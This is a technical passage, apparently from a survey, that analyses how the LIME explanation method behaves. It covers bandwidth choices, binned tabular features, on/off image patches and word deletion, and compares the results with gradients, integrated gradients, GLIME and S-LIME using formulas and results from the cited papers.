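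A default run does not produce these weights, even though 0.25 is the package's default bandwidth for images. With the default cosine distance, a half-covered image keeps a weight of about 0.50. Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance, following the 2016 paper, but kept the bandwidth meant for cosine distance. Their experiments therefore show what happens when the bandwidth is far too small for the distance in use, not that LIME's image explanations collapse under the default settings.

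They tested 100 ImageNet photographs, one from each of 100 classes, on ResNet18 and a small Swin transformer. The overlap measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches that two top-20 lists share divided by the number that appear in either. They averaged it over pairs of 10 random seeds. At a bandwidth of 0.25, LIME scored about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. For an image with 40 patches, two random lists of 20 would score about 0.33, so LIME's ranking was little better than chance. Its $R^2$ was close to zero, as expected for a nearly constant surrogate.

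Removing the penalty made LIME a little more stable at this bandwidth, so the penalty is only part of the problem. Tan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the regression becoming nearly singular without the penalty, which is the image counterpart of having only one usable point. Removing the weights helped more, but it also changes what LIME explains, since the surrogate then describes a much wider neighbourhood. At a bandwidth of 5, the weights are substantial and neither change makes much difference.

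Their own framework, GLIME, moves the locality from the weights into the sampling. One version, GLIME-Binomial, aims at the same target as weighted LIME. It keeps each patch on with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\nu^2}},$$

independently of the others, and weights all samples equally. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, is the Gaussian sampling from the stability test in the previous section. Both gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

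For GLIME-Binomial at a bandwidth of 0.25, I would not put much weight on that stability.

At that setting, the formula switches each patch off with probability $10^{-7}$, so 1,024 samples of an image with 20 patches will almost certainly all be copies of the original picture. No method can rank the patches from identical copies. Yet the reported Jaccard index for that number of samples is 0.998, higher than the 0.661 at a bandwidth of 5. Either the ranking came from something other than the model's outputs, such as the order in which the software lists tied patches, or the experiment used a different probability from the published one. GLIME-Gauss doesn't have this problem, so its scores of around 0.9 are more convincing.

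Tan and colleagues also asked ten participants to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well explanations helped them understand a wrong prediction. LIME averaged 2.33 and GLIME 3.42. The gap was smaller for correct predictions, where LIME averaged 2.96 and GLIME 3.37.

### What the sample-size bounds do and don't prove

Tan and colleagues support the comparison with two theorems. Each gives a number of samples that is enough to bring the explanation within $\epsilon$ of its limit with probability $1-\delta$. Leaving out constants and a common factor of $\epsilon^{-2}\log(4d/\delta)$, the numbers are:

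| Method | Sufficient number of samples |
|---|---|
| LIME, as stated in the main text | $d^9\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\nu^2}$ |
| LIME, as proved in the appendix | $d^5\,2^{4d}\,e^{4/\nu^2}$ |
| GLIME-Binomial | $d^5\,e^{4/\nu^2}$ |

The main text concludes that LIME needs exponentially more samples, both in the number of patches and in $1/\nu^2$. However, the appendix proves a smaller bound for LIME than the main text states, and under this bound the dependence on $\nu$ is the same for both methods. The remaining difference is a factor of $2^{4d}$, or about $10^{24}$ for $d = 20$ patches.

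Both results are also upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so a large bound for LIME doesn't prove that LIME needs that many. The weighted spread gives a more direct comparison. At a bandwidth of 0.25 with 20 patches, $S$ reaches the package's penalty of 1 after about nine trillion samples for LIME and about nine million for GLIME-Binomial, a factor of $2^{20}$, or roughly a million. Nine million queries per image is still impractical. GLIME-Binomial needs that many because, at this bandwidth, the distribution it samples from practically never turns a patch off.

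The bound that Agarwal and colleagues prove for continuous LIME has a different oddity. For a model with outputs between −1 and 1, it asks for

$$n\;\ge\; C\,\frac{d\ln(d/\delta)}{\min\!\big(\epsilon\sigma^2,\;\epsilon\sigma^3/\|x_0\|,\;\|x_0\|,\;1/\sigma^2\big)^2}$$

samples, where $C$ is a constant. When $\sigma$ is small, this grows like $1/\sigma^6$. Between $\sigma^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$, the range of their bankruptcy experiment, the requirement rises by a factor of up to a million, even though the narrower samples converged faster, as noted earlier.

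Part of the growth comes from the missing intercept in the proof, as explained earlier. But some growth is unavoidable because the theorem assumes only that the outputs are bounded, which allows a model that jumps from −1 to 1 at the anchor point. The outputs on either side of the jump differ by 2 however narrow the cloud is, and dividing that difference by smaller steps magnifies the sampling noise. The fitted slope has a standard deviation of $0.60/(\sigma\sqrt n)$, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy has to grow at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$.

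For a smooth model, the sampling error is of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$, as shown earlier, so the number of samples needed falls in proportion to $\sigma^2$. The networks in the experiment were smooth, so they followed this rule rather than the worst case.

The paper's companion result for SmoothGrad instead assumes that the gradient's length is at most $G$. It requires about $(G/\epsilon)^2\ln(d/\delta)$ samples, which doesn't depend on $\sigma$. Under the same assumption, and with an intercept, the number of samples continuous LIME requires wouldn't grow as $\sigma$ shrinks either.

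### Rounding sets a floor

So with local sampling, no penalty and a smooth model, smaller is better until the model's own arithmetic gets in the way. The trade-off resembles the earlier one for finite differences: outputs that are off by up to $\epsilon$ can shift the slope for one feature by about $\epsilon/\sigma$, while averaging the gradient over the cloud adds an error of about $\tfrac12M\sigma^2$, where $M$ is the size of the third derivative. The sum of the two is smallest at

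$$\sigma=(\epsilon/M)^{1/3}.$$

The table uses $M=1$, with the feature measured in standard deviations. For 32-bit outputs it uses $\epsilon=1.2\times10^{-7}$, the gap between 1 and the next larger 32-bit number. This value leaves a little room for rounding inside the network.

| Model's outputs | $\epsilon$ | Best $\sigma$ | Error at that $\sigma$, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 0.00000012 | 0.005 | 0.00004 |
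| Rounded to 4 decimals | 0.00005 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Rounded to 3 decimals | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| Rounded to 2 decimals | 0.005 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

These are worst cases, in which the rounding errors all shift the slope in the same direction. When the errors are effectively random, averaging over thousands of samples cancels most of them, and a narrower cloud does no harm. But there is rarely a reason to use one, since an error of 0.00004 is already far too small to matter to anyone reading an explanation.

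Rounded outputs from a commercial service are a more practical concern, and they can also produce zeros. Suppose a service rounds probabilities to two decimals, and the true probability rises by 0.2 per standard deviation of the feature. With $\sigma=0.01$, the true outputs vary by only about 0.002. If the probability at the anchor point is midway between two rounding boundaries, nearly all the samples get the same rounded probability, and the fitted slope is 0.035. If it is exactly on a boundary, half the samples get a probability 0.01 higher than the other half, and the slope is 0.40. With $\sigma=0.05$, the outputs vary by about one rounding step, and the slope is 0.2 in both cases, apart from sampling noise.

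## What happens when features are sorted into bins?

By default, LIME fits its surrogate for tabular data using only whether each value falls in the same quartile bin as the anchor point's value. The resulting explanation is therefore not an estimate of the gradient, even with a sensible bandwidth and a harmless penalty.

Let $z_j$ be 1 if feature $j$ of a sample lands in the anchor point's bin and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\alpha_j$ be the weighted share of samples with $z_j=1$. The package draws the features independently and its weights multiply across features, so with unlimited samples and no penalty each coefficient is the covariance of $z_j$ with the output, divided by the variance of $z_j$. The variance is $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$. The covariance is the same product times the gap between the average output inside the bin and the average output outside it. Hence

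$$\beta_j=\text{(average output inside the bin)}-\text{(average output outside it)}.$$

This holds for any bounded model. Suppose a credit score rises by 0.01 for every year of age, the quartiles are 30, 41 and 55 as before, and the average ages in the four bins are 25, 35, 48 and 64. For a customer aged 34, the average age is 35 inside the bin and 45.7 across the other three, so the coefficient is −0.11. For a customer aged 42, it is +0.07. The derivative is 0.01 for both. The first coefficient correctly shows that people between 30 and 41 score lower on average than the rest, but a customer would be wrong to conclude from it that getting older lowers the score.

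### The formula for a linear model

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg worked out these averages for a linear model $f(x)=a\cdot x+b$. They assumed Gaussian training data with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, and bins cut at the quantiles of that Gaussian. They also weighted samples by their true distance from the anchor point, $\exp(-\|x-x_0\|^2/2\nu^2)$, whereas the package counts differing bins. With unlimited samples and no penalty, the coefficient of feature $j$ is

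$$\beta_j=\frac{-a_j\,\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)}.$$

The number $a_j$ is the model's partial derivative with respect to feature $j$. To define the other two symbols, recall that Gaussian samples with Gaussian weights act like unweighted samples from another Gaussian, with centre $m$ and width $s$ as given earlier. Let $p_j$ be its density for feature $j$, and let $q_j^-$ and $q_j^+$ be the lower and upper edges of the anchor point's bin. Then $\alpha_j$ is the probability that $p_j$ gives to the bin, and

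$$\theta_j=s^2\big(p_j(q_j^+)-p_j(q_j^-)\big).$$

The formula is again a difference of averages. The average value of the feature is $m_j-\theta_j/\alpha_j$ inside the bin and $m_j+\theta_j/(1-\alpha_j)$ outside it. Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by $a_j$ gives $\beta_j$.

In the paper's analysis, the coefficient is proportional to the partial derivative, so a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero. But the factor of proportionality can be negative, and it differs from feature to feature because it depends on the bandwidth and on where the anchor point lies in its bin.

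Garreau and von Luxburg tested the formula on $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$ with ten features, eight of them unused, drawing 10,000 samples in each of 20 runs. At bandwidth 1, the first two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the rest were zero apart from sampling noise. The derivative has magnitude 10 for both features, yet the first appears to matter almost three times as much as the second. When they lowered the bandwidth to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, but the first kept a clearly non-zero coefficient.

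### When a feature switches off

A coefficient is zero whenever $\theta_j$ is zero, however steep the model is. This happens if the density is equally high at both edges of the bin, which for a Gaussian means that its centre $m_j$ sits exactly at the bin's midpoint. Solving for the bandwidth gives the condition

$$\nu^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{2x_{0,j}-q_j^--q_j^+}{q_j^-+q_j^+-2\mu_j},$$

which has a solution only if the right-hand side is positive.

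As the bandwidth grows from zero, $m_j$ moves from the anchor point to the training mean. It passes the midpoint of the bin only if the anchor point is in the half of its bin farther from the mean. The outermost bins of a Gaussian have no midpoint, so the problem can occur only in the inner bins. With quartile bins, about 24% of inputs have a switch-off bandwidth for any given feature, and that bandwidth is always below $\sigma$.

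A coefficient is exactly zero only when the bandwidth happens to equal a critical value, but it is small near that value, and its sign is reversed beyond it. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users should not put much trust in the size of the coefficients. They also expect that coefficients can still vanish when a ridge penalty is added.

### Shrinking the bandwidth leads to the nearest edge

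Shrinking the bandwidth makes the coefficient approach the gradient when the fit uses the original features, but not when it uses binned features, even with unlimited samples.

Suppose the upper edge is the nearer one, at distance $\delta$ from the anchor point. As $\nu$ shrinks, almost all the weight lies inside the bin, so $\alpha_j$ tends to 1. What little weight is left outside lies just beyond the upper edge, because the Gaussian density there is far higher than at the lower edge. Hence $\theta_j\approx s^2p_j(q_j^+)$. The usual approximation for the tail of a Gaussian gives $1-\alpha_j\approx s^2p_j(q_j^+)/\delta$. Dividing one by the other leaves

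$$\beta_j\to-a_j\,\delta .$$

If the lower edge is nearer, the same steps give $+a_j\delta$. In both cases the limit is the slope times the signed distance from the nearest edge to the anchor point, because the average inside the bin converges to the anchor point and the average outside converges to that edge.

The table shows two anchor points in the same bin, $(-0.67,\,0)$, of a standardised feature. The model's slope is 1 throughout.

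| Bandwidth $\nu$ | Coefficient at $x_0=-0.2$ | Coefficient at $x_0=-0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| unlimited | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| 1 | −0.34 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | −0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | −0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| limit at zero | −0.20 | 0.17 |

At −0.2, the upper edge is nearer, and the coefficient has the wrong sign at every bandwidth. At −0.5, the lower edge is nearer, and the coefficient changes sign as the bandwidth shrinks, passing through zero at 0.69. No value in either column is close to 1.

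For a continuous non-linear model that doesn't grow too fast, the same argument gives the limit $f(x_0)-f(x_0')$, where $x_0'$ is the anchor point with feature $j$ moved to the nearest bin edge. This limit is the numerator of a finite difference whose step never shrinks. Dividing it by the signed distance between the two points would give an estimate of the derivative, but the step depends on where the training data's quartiles fall.

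This limit won't appear in practice. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that, with a finite number of samples, a tiny bandwidth leaves weight only on samples inside the anchor point's bins. Every $z_j$ is then 1, and the surrogate is a constant. At −0.2 with a bandwidth of 0.05, 5,000 samples and a ridge penalty of 1, the coefficient would be about −0.002 instead of −0.21. This is the weight collapse described in the previous section, and it happens sooner with bins because only samples beyond the bin's edge carry information about the coefficient.

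### The surrogate misses a linear model

A surrogate built on bins can't reproduce even a linear model at the anchor point. All its inputs are 1 there, so its value is the intercept plus all the coefficients, and the theorem puts that at

$$f(m)-\sum_j\frac{a_j\theta_j}{\alpha_j}.$$

The surrogate's prediction at the anchor point equals the model's output at the average position of the weighted samples inside the anchor point's bins. With one feature, $x_0=-0.2$ and a bandwidth of 1, that position is −0.32, so the surrogate's error is −0.12 times the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg repeated their first experiment 100 times and found that the errors clustered around the value given by their formula rather than zero.

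They also tried the formula on a non-linear model, although it covers only the linear case. They trained a kernel ridge regression (a smooth non-linear model) on the Boston housing data, which has 13 features, using a Gaussian kernel of scale 5. They then estimated the model's partial derivatives at the anchor point and substituted them for $a_j$ in the formula. The predicted coefficients roughly agreed with those from 20 runs of LIME at bandwidth 1. I think this is a mild test, because a model with so wide a kernel is probably close to linear over the neighbourhood. The result supports the formula, including its distorting factors, but is not evidence that LIME's coefficients match the gradient.

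### The package's own weights

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the LIME package's default weights, $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of features whose bin differs from the anchor point's. For a given $k$, a sample just across a bin edge gets the same weight as one at the far end of the data.

For a linear model the bandwidth then cancels. Feature $j$'s own part of the weight is constant inside the bin and constant outside it, so it can't shift either average. What remains is

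$$\beta_j=a_j\times\big(\text{mean of the anchor's bin}-\text{average of the other bins' means}\big),$$

where the means are those of the values LIME draws in each bin. The credit-score example is therefore exact at any bandwidth, and no choice of bandwidth can switch a feature off in a linear model. (The paper misstates the default bandwidth as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, but for linear models the slip makes no difference.)

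The number of bins can still reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. Suppose the training data are spread evenly over $[-10,10]$ and the anchor point is at 1. With four bins, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and the coefficient is 3.3 times the slope. With five bins, the anchor point falls in the middle one, whose mean is 0, and the other four means also average to 0, so the coefficient is zero whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment with ten features, and all ten coefficients dropped to about zero when they went from four bins to five. The package's quartile and decile options both give an even number of bins, which avoids a central bin when the data are symmetric, but skewed data or a custom set of bins can still cause the cancellation.

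Apart from sampling noise, LIME gives the same explanation to any two points that fall in the same bin for every feature, and a small step over a bin edge can change the explanation greatly. For a linear model and a standardised, normally distributed feature with quartile bins, LIME's coefficient is the model's slope multiplied by about −1.7, −0.4, 0.4 or 1.7, from the lowest bin to the highest. A customer 0.69 standard deviations above the mean therefore gets a coefficient about four times as large as a customer at 0.66, because a bin edge lies between them. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may account for some of the instability that other researchers have reported in LIME.

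They also mention thinner bins as a remedy for users who care about the exact position of the anchor point. Thinner bins do make the explanation respond to that position, but they don't lead to the gradient. For a linear model, the mean of a very thin bin is the anchor point's own value, and the average of all the others is close to the overall mean. The coefficient tends to $a_j(x_{0,j}-\mu_j)$, the slope times the distance from the average. This is the attribution that kernel SHAP gives for a linear model. (SHAP is a method that divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features.)

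### Non-linear models

For a model with interactions, the averages inside and outside the bin are also taken over all the other features, and the default weights barely keep those features' values near the anchor point. With 16 features and quartile bins, a feature stays in the anchor point's bin in 26% of the weighted samples, compared with 25% without weights.

Consider $f(x)=x_1(x_2-0.5)$ at the anchor point $(2,2)$, with standardised normal features. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1.5. In the binned fit, the coefficient of $x_1$ is 1.69 times the average of $x_2-0.5$ over the weighted samples. At the default bandwidth for two features, $x_2$ averages only 0.16, so the coefficient is −0.58. Adding 14 columns that the model never uses raises the default bandwidth and changes the coefficient to −0.82. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that unused features get coefficients of zero, but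 adding them can still change the other coefficients because the default bandwidth depends on the number of features.

In this example, the coefficient turns positive when the bandwidth falls below about 0.63, and it tends to 1.3 as the bandwidth shrinks further. Garreau and von Luxburg observed a similar sign change on real data, in a kernel regression trained on the UCI wine data. They call it worrying because two users with different bandwidths could reach opposite conclusions about whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

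They also state that with the package's weights every coefficient tends to zero as the bandwidth shrinks. This can't be true with unlimited samples, since their own formula for linear models doesn't contain the bandwidth. Each coefficient instead tends to the average output over the anchor point's bins minus the average output when feature $j$ alone is in another bin. Their plots show zeros at small bandwidths, but those runs used 1,000 samples and a ridge penalty of 1, which is enough to produce these zeros. At ordinary bandwidths with 5,000 samples, the penalty reduces each coefficient by only about 0.1%.

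LIME can give a feature a nonzero coefficient when the model is flat around the anchor point and has a bump somewhere else. Suppose a model of two features outputs 1 in a single cell of the four-by-four grid of bins and 0 everywhere else. The default coefficient of the first feature is 0.34 for an anchor point inside that cell and still 0.22 for one in a different row of the same column, whether the bump is one row away or three. The gradient is zero in both places. The coefficient is nonzero because it compares the anchor point's column with the other columns, and the anchor point's column contains the bump. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a decision tree trained on a bump. They found the same artefact with a smooth Gaussian bump, so the tree's jumps aren't the cause.

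These alignments are rarer with many features. The paper suggests that weights based on the actual values, not only the bins, might reduce the effect. They might, but *Explaining the Explainer* used such weights, and with them the choice of bandwidth can make LIME's explanation omit a feature that a linear model uses.

### With the bins turned off

Setting `discretize_continuous` to false fits the surrogate to the features' values instead of their bins, so its coefficients become slopes again. Both customers in the credit-score example would get 0.01 per year, once the coefficient is divided by the standard deviation of age. For a non-linear model, the slope still differs from the gradient at the anchor point because the neighbourhood is wide and the samples are centred on the training mean. A user can adjust where the samples fall to address this, but with bins, no sampling width or bandwidth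 is small enough to make the coefficients approach the gradient.

There are good reasons to keep the bins. "Age between 30 and 41" is easier to read than a slope per standard deviation, and people often want to compare a customer with other customers, which a derivative doesn't do. Bins can also describe effects that a straight line misses. For example, $f(x)=x^2$ is a crude model of a risk that rises at both extremes of a standardised feature. With the anchor point at 0.1, the gradient is 0.2 and the package's fit without bins gives 0.13. The binned coefficient is −1.1, which correctly shows that values in this range go with much lower risk than values elsewhere.

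Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared LIME with and without bins on a random forest that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. Over 120 people, the median weighted $R^2$ was 0.545 without bins and about 0.62 with them. This is only weak evidence in favour of bins, because the two settings draw different samples and each surrogate is scored separately. A fit of 0.62 is also too low to establish what a coefficient means.

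The same study shows that the effect of binning depends on where it happens. With LIME's bins off, Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin before passing it to the forest, which made the model's output constant in age within each bin. LIME's coefficient for age was still a slope. With ten equal-width bins, it changed by a median of 0.0001, far less than the 0.0023 by which it varied between two runs on unchanged inputs. With three bins, it changed by 0.0073. LIME's samples spread over many years of age, so a line fitted across ten small steps has nearly the same slope as one fitted to the original forest.

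## What does LIME measure when features are switched on and off?

For images and text, LIME either paints over a patch or leaves it alone, and either deletes a word or keeps it. It cannot change a patch or word by a small amount, so the perturbed samples stay at least a fixed distance from the anchor point, however small the bandwidth. As the bandwidth shrinks, the coefficients tend to averages of the model's derivatives between the anchor point and the baseline, which in general differ from the gradient at the anchor point.

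### Samples on the corners of a box

Take an image $x_0$ with $d$ patches and a baseline image $b$. If $z_j$ is 1 when patch $j$ is intact and 0 when it is painted over, a pixel $u$ in that patch has the value

$$x_u=b_u+z_j\,(x_{0,u}-b_u).$$

The model's output on the resulting picture is $g(z)$. The possible pictures are the $2^d$ corners of a box, with the anchor point at one corner and the baseline at the opposite one. Most corners are far from the anchor point. On ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues measured a typical distance of about 0.7 times the length of the image's pixel vector. A black baseline would give this figure, because blacking out half of the image removes about half of the squared length, and $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$.

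The box also extends in only one direction from the anchor point. With a black baseline, every sample is darker than the original, so the fit doesn't measure how the model responds when a patch gets brighter.

### The two limits of the bandwidth

In a fit with an intercept, no penalty and unlimited samples, the full image keeps its weight of 1 as the bandwidth shrinks. The weight $w_1$ of an image with one patch missing goes to zero, and the weight $w_2$ of an image with two patches missing goes to zero so much faster that $w_2/w_1$ also goes to zero.

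The full image and the $d$ single removals make $d+1$ points, and a linear formula with an intercept has $d+1$ unknowns, so one surrogate passes through all of them exactly. Its weighted error comes only from the remaining corners and is at most a constant times $w_2$. The best surrogate has no larger error, so its squared miss at each single removal is at most a constant times $w_2/w_1$, which goes to zero. Each coefficient therefore tends to the removal difference:

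$$\beta_j\to f(x_0)-f(x_0\text{ with patch }j\text{ off}).$$

LIME's image sampler almost never reaches this limit because its samples rarely remove just one feature. Computing the removal differences directly takes $d+1$ queries.

At the other extreme, a very large bandwidth gives all samples the same weight. The $z_j$ are then independent coin flips with variance ¼, and the slope formula gives

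$$\beta_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_j,g)}{1/4}=2\big(\mathbb{E}[g\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[g]\big).$$

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) derive this limit in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* from a longer formula that covers every bandwidth. Since $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is the midpoint between the average output with the patch on and the average with it off, the coefficient is also the difference between those averages, which is the effect of removing patch $j$, averaged over all ways of removing some of the other patches.

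With the kernel that Tan and colleagues use, each missing patch multiplies a sample's weight by the same factor. The fit is therefore equivalent to GLIME-Binomial, which keeps each patch on with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-1/\nu^2})$. The coefficient is the average effect of removing patch $j$ from images sampled this way. As $\nu$ shrinks, $p$ tends to 1 and only the full image is left, while as $\nu$ grows, $p$ tends to ½.

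At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the LIME package's cosine weights are close to the wide limit, although they don't split into one factor per patch. With 60 patches, a typical sample has about 30 missing, and near that point each further missing patch lowers the weight by only about 5%. This weighting is roughly equivalent to keeping each patch with probability 0.51. With the default settings, an image coefficient therefore describes what a patch adds when about half of the other patches are missing.

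### Three small models

The table compares the resulting explanations for three simple models, all with a baseline of zero. Entries are for the first feature, and the other features have the same values.

| | $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ | $x^2$ at 2 | $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient × (input − baseline) | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Removal difference | 0 | 4 | 1 |
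| LIME, wide bandwidth | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 4 | 0.33 |

The model $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ resembles a classifier that is certain when it sees either of two patches. Its output is 1 at every corner except $(0,0)$. Starting from the full image, neither removing one patch nor slightly changing its brightness affects the output, so the removal difference and the gradient are both zero. If the other patch is already missing, removing the first lowers the output by 1. Wide-bandwidth LIME averages these two removal effects and gives 0.5. Integrated gradients also gives 0.5, because the derivative along the path $(t,t)$ is 1 up to $t=½$ and 0 after that.

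With Tan and colleagues' kernel, the coefficient is the probability that the other patch is off. It falls from 0.5 at a very large bandwidth to 0.27 at a bandwidth of 1 and 0.02 at a bandwidth of 0.5. Making LIME more local therefore removes redundant patches like these from the explanation, even though the classifier relies on them.

For $x^2$ at $x = 2$, LIME has only two distinct samples, one with the feature on and one with it off, so it returns the removal difference of 4 at any bandwidth. The gradient there is also 4, but this is a coincidence. At $x = 3$, the gradient is 6 and the removal difference is 9. The two numbers also have different units, since a removal difference is an amount of output and a gradient is output per unit of input.

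The product $x_1x_2x_3$ is 1 only when all three features are on. Removing one feature from the full input therefore drops the output from 1 to 0, but removing it has no effect if either of the others is already missing. Both others are present in a quarter of the samples, so each feature's coefficient is ¼. Garreau and Mardaoui prove the corresponding result for a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of some shape is lit. If the shape spreads over $p$ patches, each patch gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$ at a large bandwidth, even if it contains only a sliver of the shape. Their runs on a handwritten digit with 1,000 samples matched the theory.

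A shape spread over ten patches would be hard to find with LIME. Only about one in a thousand samples contains the whole shape, and each coefficient is 0.002, about as large as its sampling error at 1,000 samples.

### Linear models and the choice of baseline

If $f$ is linear in the pixels with slopes $\lambda_u$, then $g$ is linear in $z$, and the fit recovers it exactly at any bandwidth. Garreau and Mardaoui give the coefficient as

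$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\text{ in patch }j}\lambda_u\,(x_{0,u}-b_u).$$

For a linear model, LIME with on/off features gives each patch a coefficient equal to the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, summed over the patch. A fit in the original features would instead return the gradient itself, at any kernel width.

A feature's difference from the baseline can reverse the sign of its attribution. For a pixel of brightness 0.5 and a positive slope $\lambda$, a black baseline gives $+0.5\lambda$ and a white one gives $-0.5\lambda$. The model and its gradient are the same in both cases. Tan and colleagues criticise LIME because its explanations change with the baseline.

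A patch that looks like its baseline gets a coefficient of zero. Garreau and Mardaoui demonstrated this on an image of a digit, using a linear model whose slopes were largest in the lower right corner. The patch there and its baseline were both entirely black, so its coefficient was zero. The package's default baseline, the patch's average colour, has a similar effect. If a linear model applies the same slope to the brightness of every pixel in a patch, the patch's coefficient is exactly zero, because the pixels' differences from their average cancel.

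### Why integrated gradients come closer than one gradient

For a smooth model, a removal effect is the integral of a derivative. The relevant derivative is the rate at which the output changes as patch $j$ moves from baseline to original:

$$\partial_jg(z)=\sum_{u\text{ in patch }j}(x_{0,u}-b_u)\,\partial_uf(x(z)),$$

where $x(z)$ is the picture described by $z$, now with values between 0 and 1 allowed. The explanations in the table all use this derivative, at different places in the box:

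- Gradient × (input − baseline) takes it at the corner where every patch is on.
- The removal difference averages it along the single edge from that corner to the picture without patch $j$.
- Wide-bandwidth LIME averages it over all edges of the box along which only patch $j$ changes.
- Integrated gradients, added up over the patch, average it along the diagonal from baseline to anchor point.

The edges and the diagonal have the same midpoint, the centre of the box. If $\partial_jg$ changes linearly across the box, as it does for every quadratic model, its average over either set equals its value at the centre, so wide-bandwidth LIME and integrated gradients agree exactly. Garreau and Mardaoui prove only the linear case and leave polynomials to future work. The simplest exception is the product of three features, for which LIME gives 0.25 and integrated gradients give 0.33. The gradient at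 the anchor point is taken at the far end of the box, where the derivative may be quite different from either average.

Garreau and Mardaoui derived integrated gradients less exactly, by replacing the model with a linear approximation between the anchor point and the baseline and applying their linear formula to it. They rejected the ordinary Taylor approximation at the anchor point because the output of the Inception V3 image network was far from linear along the line to the baseline, and because the gradient can be close to zero where a network is very confident.

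They then compared the two methods on 1,000 images from each of two collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) and the 2017 ImageNet challenge. They used 20 steps along the path for integrated gradients. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the two methods' lists of top-ranked patches.

| Images | Model | Accuracy | Overlap of top 5 | Overlap of top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | one hidden layer | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
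| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 layers | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 layers | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

With 60 patches, two random lists of five would overlap by about 0.05. (For lists of ten, Garreau and Mardaoui give 0.06, but the correct figure is about 0.09.) An overlap of 0.43 means the two lists share three of their five patches, so agreement is far better than chance even for the ImageNet networks.

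The quadratic result predicts the near-perfect overlap in the first row, where the model has little curvature. In deeper networks, many patches interact, and the average over the edges need not match the average over the diagonal. Sampling noise probably explains part of the gap too. If the linear fit typically misses the output by 0.2, each coefficient from 1,000 samples has a standard error of 0.013. Sixty coefficients that add up to 0.9 average 0.015, so two runs of LIME on the same photograph could put different patches in the top five.

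Garreau and Mardaoui also report that the coefficient values differ considerably even where the lists overlap. Integrated gradients are therefore reasonable for guessing which patches LIME would highlight, but not how large their coefficients would be. They need much less computation than LIME, with 20 gradients instead of 1,000 queries.

### Fading a patch instead of removing it

To fade image patches in S-LIME, Gaudel and colleagues draw each $z_j$ uniformly between $1-\sigma$ and 1, where $\sigma$ is now the largest allowed fade. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the coefficient tends to $\partial_jg$ at the full image:

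$$\beta_j\to\sum_{u\text{ in patch }j}(x_{0,u}-b_u)\,\partial_uf(x_0).$$

Fading therefore gives a derivative equal to the gradient times (input − baseline), summed over the patch, rather than the gradient itself. This is how much the output would change if the patch faded completely and the output kept changing at its initial rate. The baseline still matters because it sets the direction of the fade. Effects of opposite sign within a patch can cancel, and fading has no effect on a patch that already matches its baseline.

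For $x^2$ at 2, a fade of up to $\sigma$ gives a slope of $8-4\sigma$. The slope is 7.6 for fades of up to 10%. When fades cover the whole range, it is 4, which equals the removal difference. For $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$, the coefficients are zero as long as no fade exceeds 50%, because the sum never falls below 1. They are 0.5 when fades cover the whole range.

The best amount of fading depends on the input. Gaudel and colleagues applied S-LIME to a ResNet (a deep neural network) that classifies the light curves of stars, with segments of the curve as features. For three example curves, $R^2$ was highest when $\sigma$ was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, respectively.

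### Words

For text, the LIME package instead draws the number of distinct words to delete uniformly from 1 to $d$, the number of distinct words in the text. It then picks that many at random and deletes every occurrence of each. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) worked out the resulting coefficients in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*.

Because some samples keep nearly all the words and others almost none, the words are correlated: if one is missing, the others are more likely to be missing too. The limit for images therefore does not carry over. For a long text, the scheme is equivalent to drawing a share $q$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeping each word with probability $q$. Let $R_j(q)$ be the average drop in output from deleting word $j$ when each other word is present with probability $q$. Solving the least-squares equations at a very large bandwidth gives

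$$\beta_j=\int_0^1 6q(1-q)\,R_j(q)\,dq .$$

The corresponding coefficient for an image is $R_j(½)$. Text coefficients thus average over all degrees of deletion, with the most weight on half-deleted texts.

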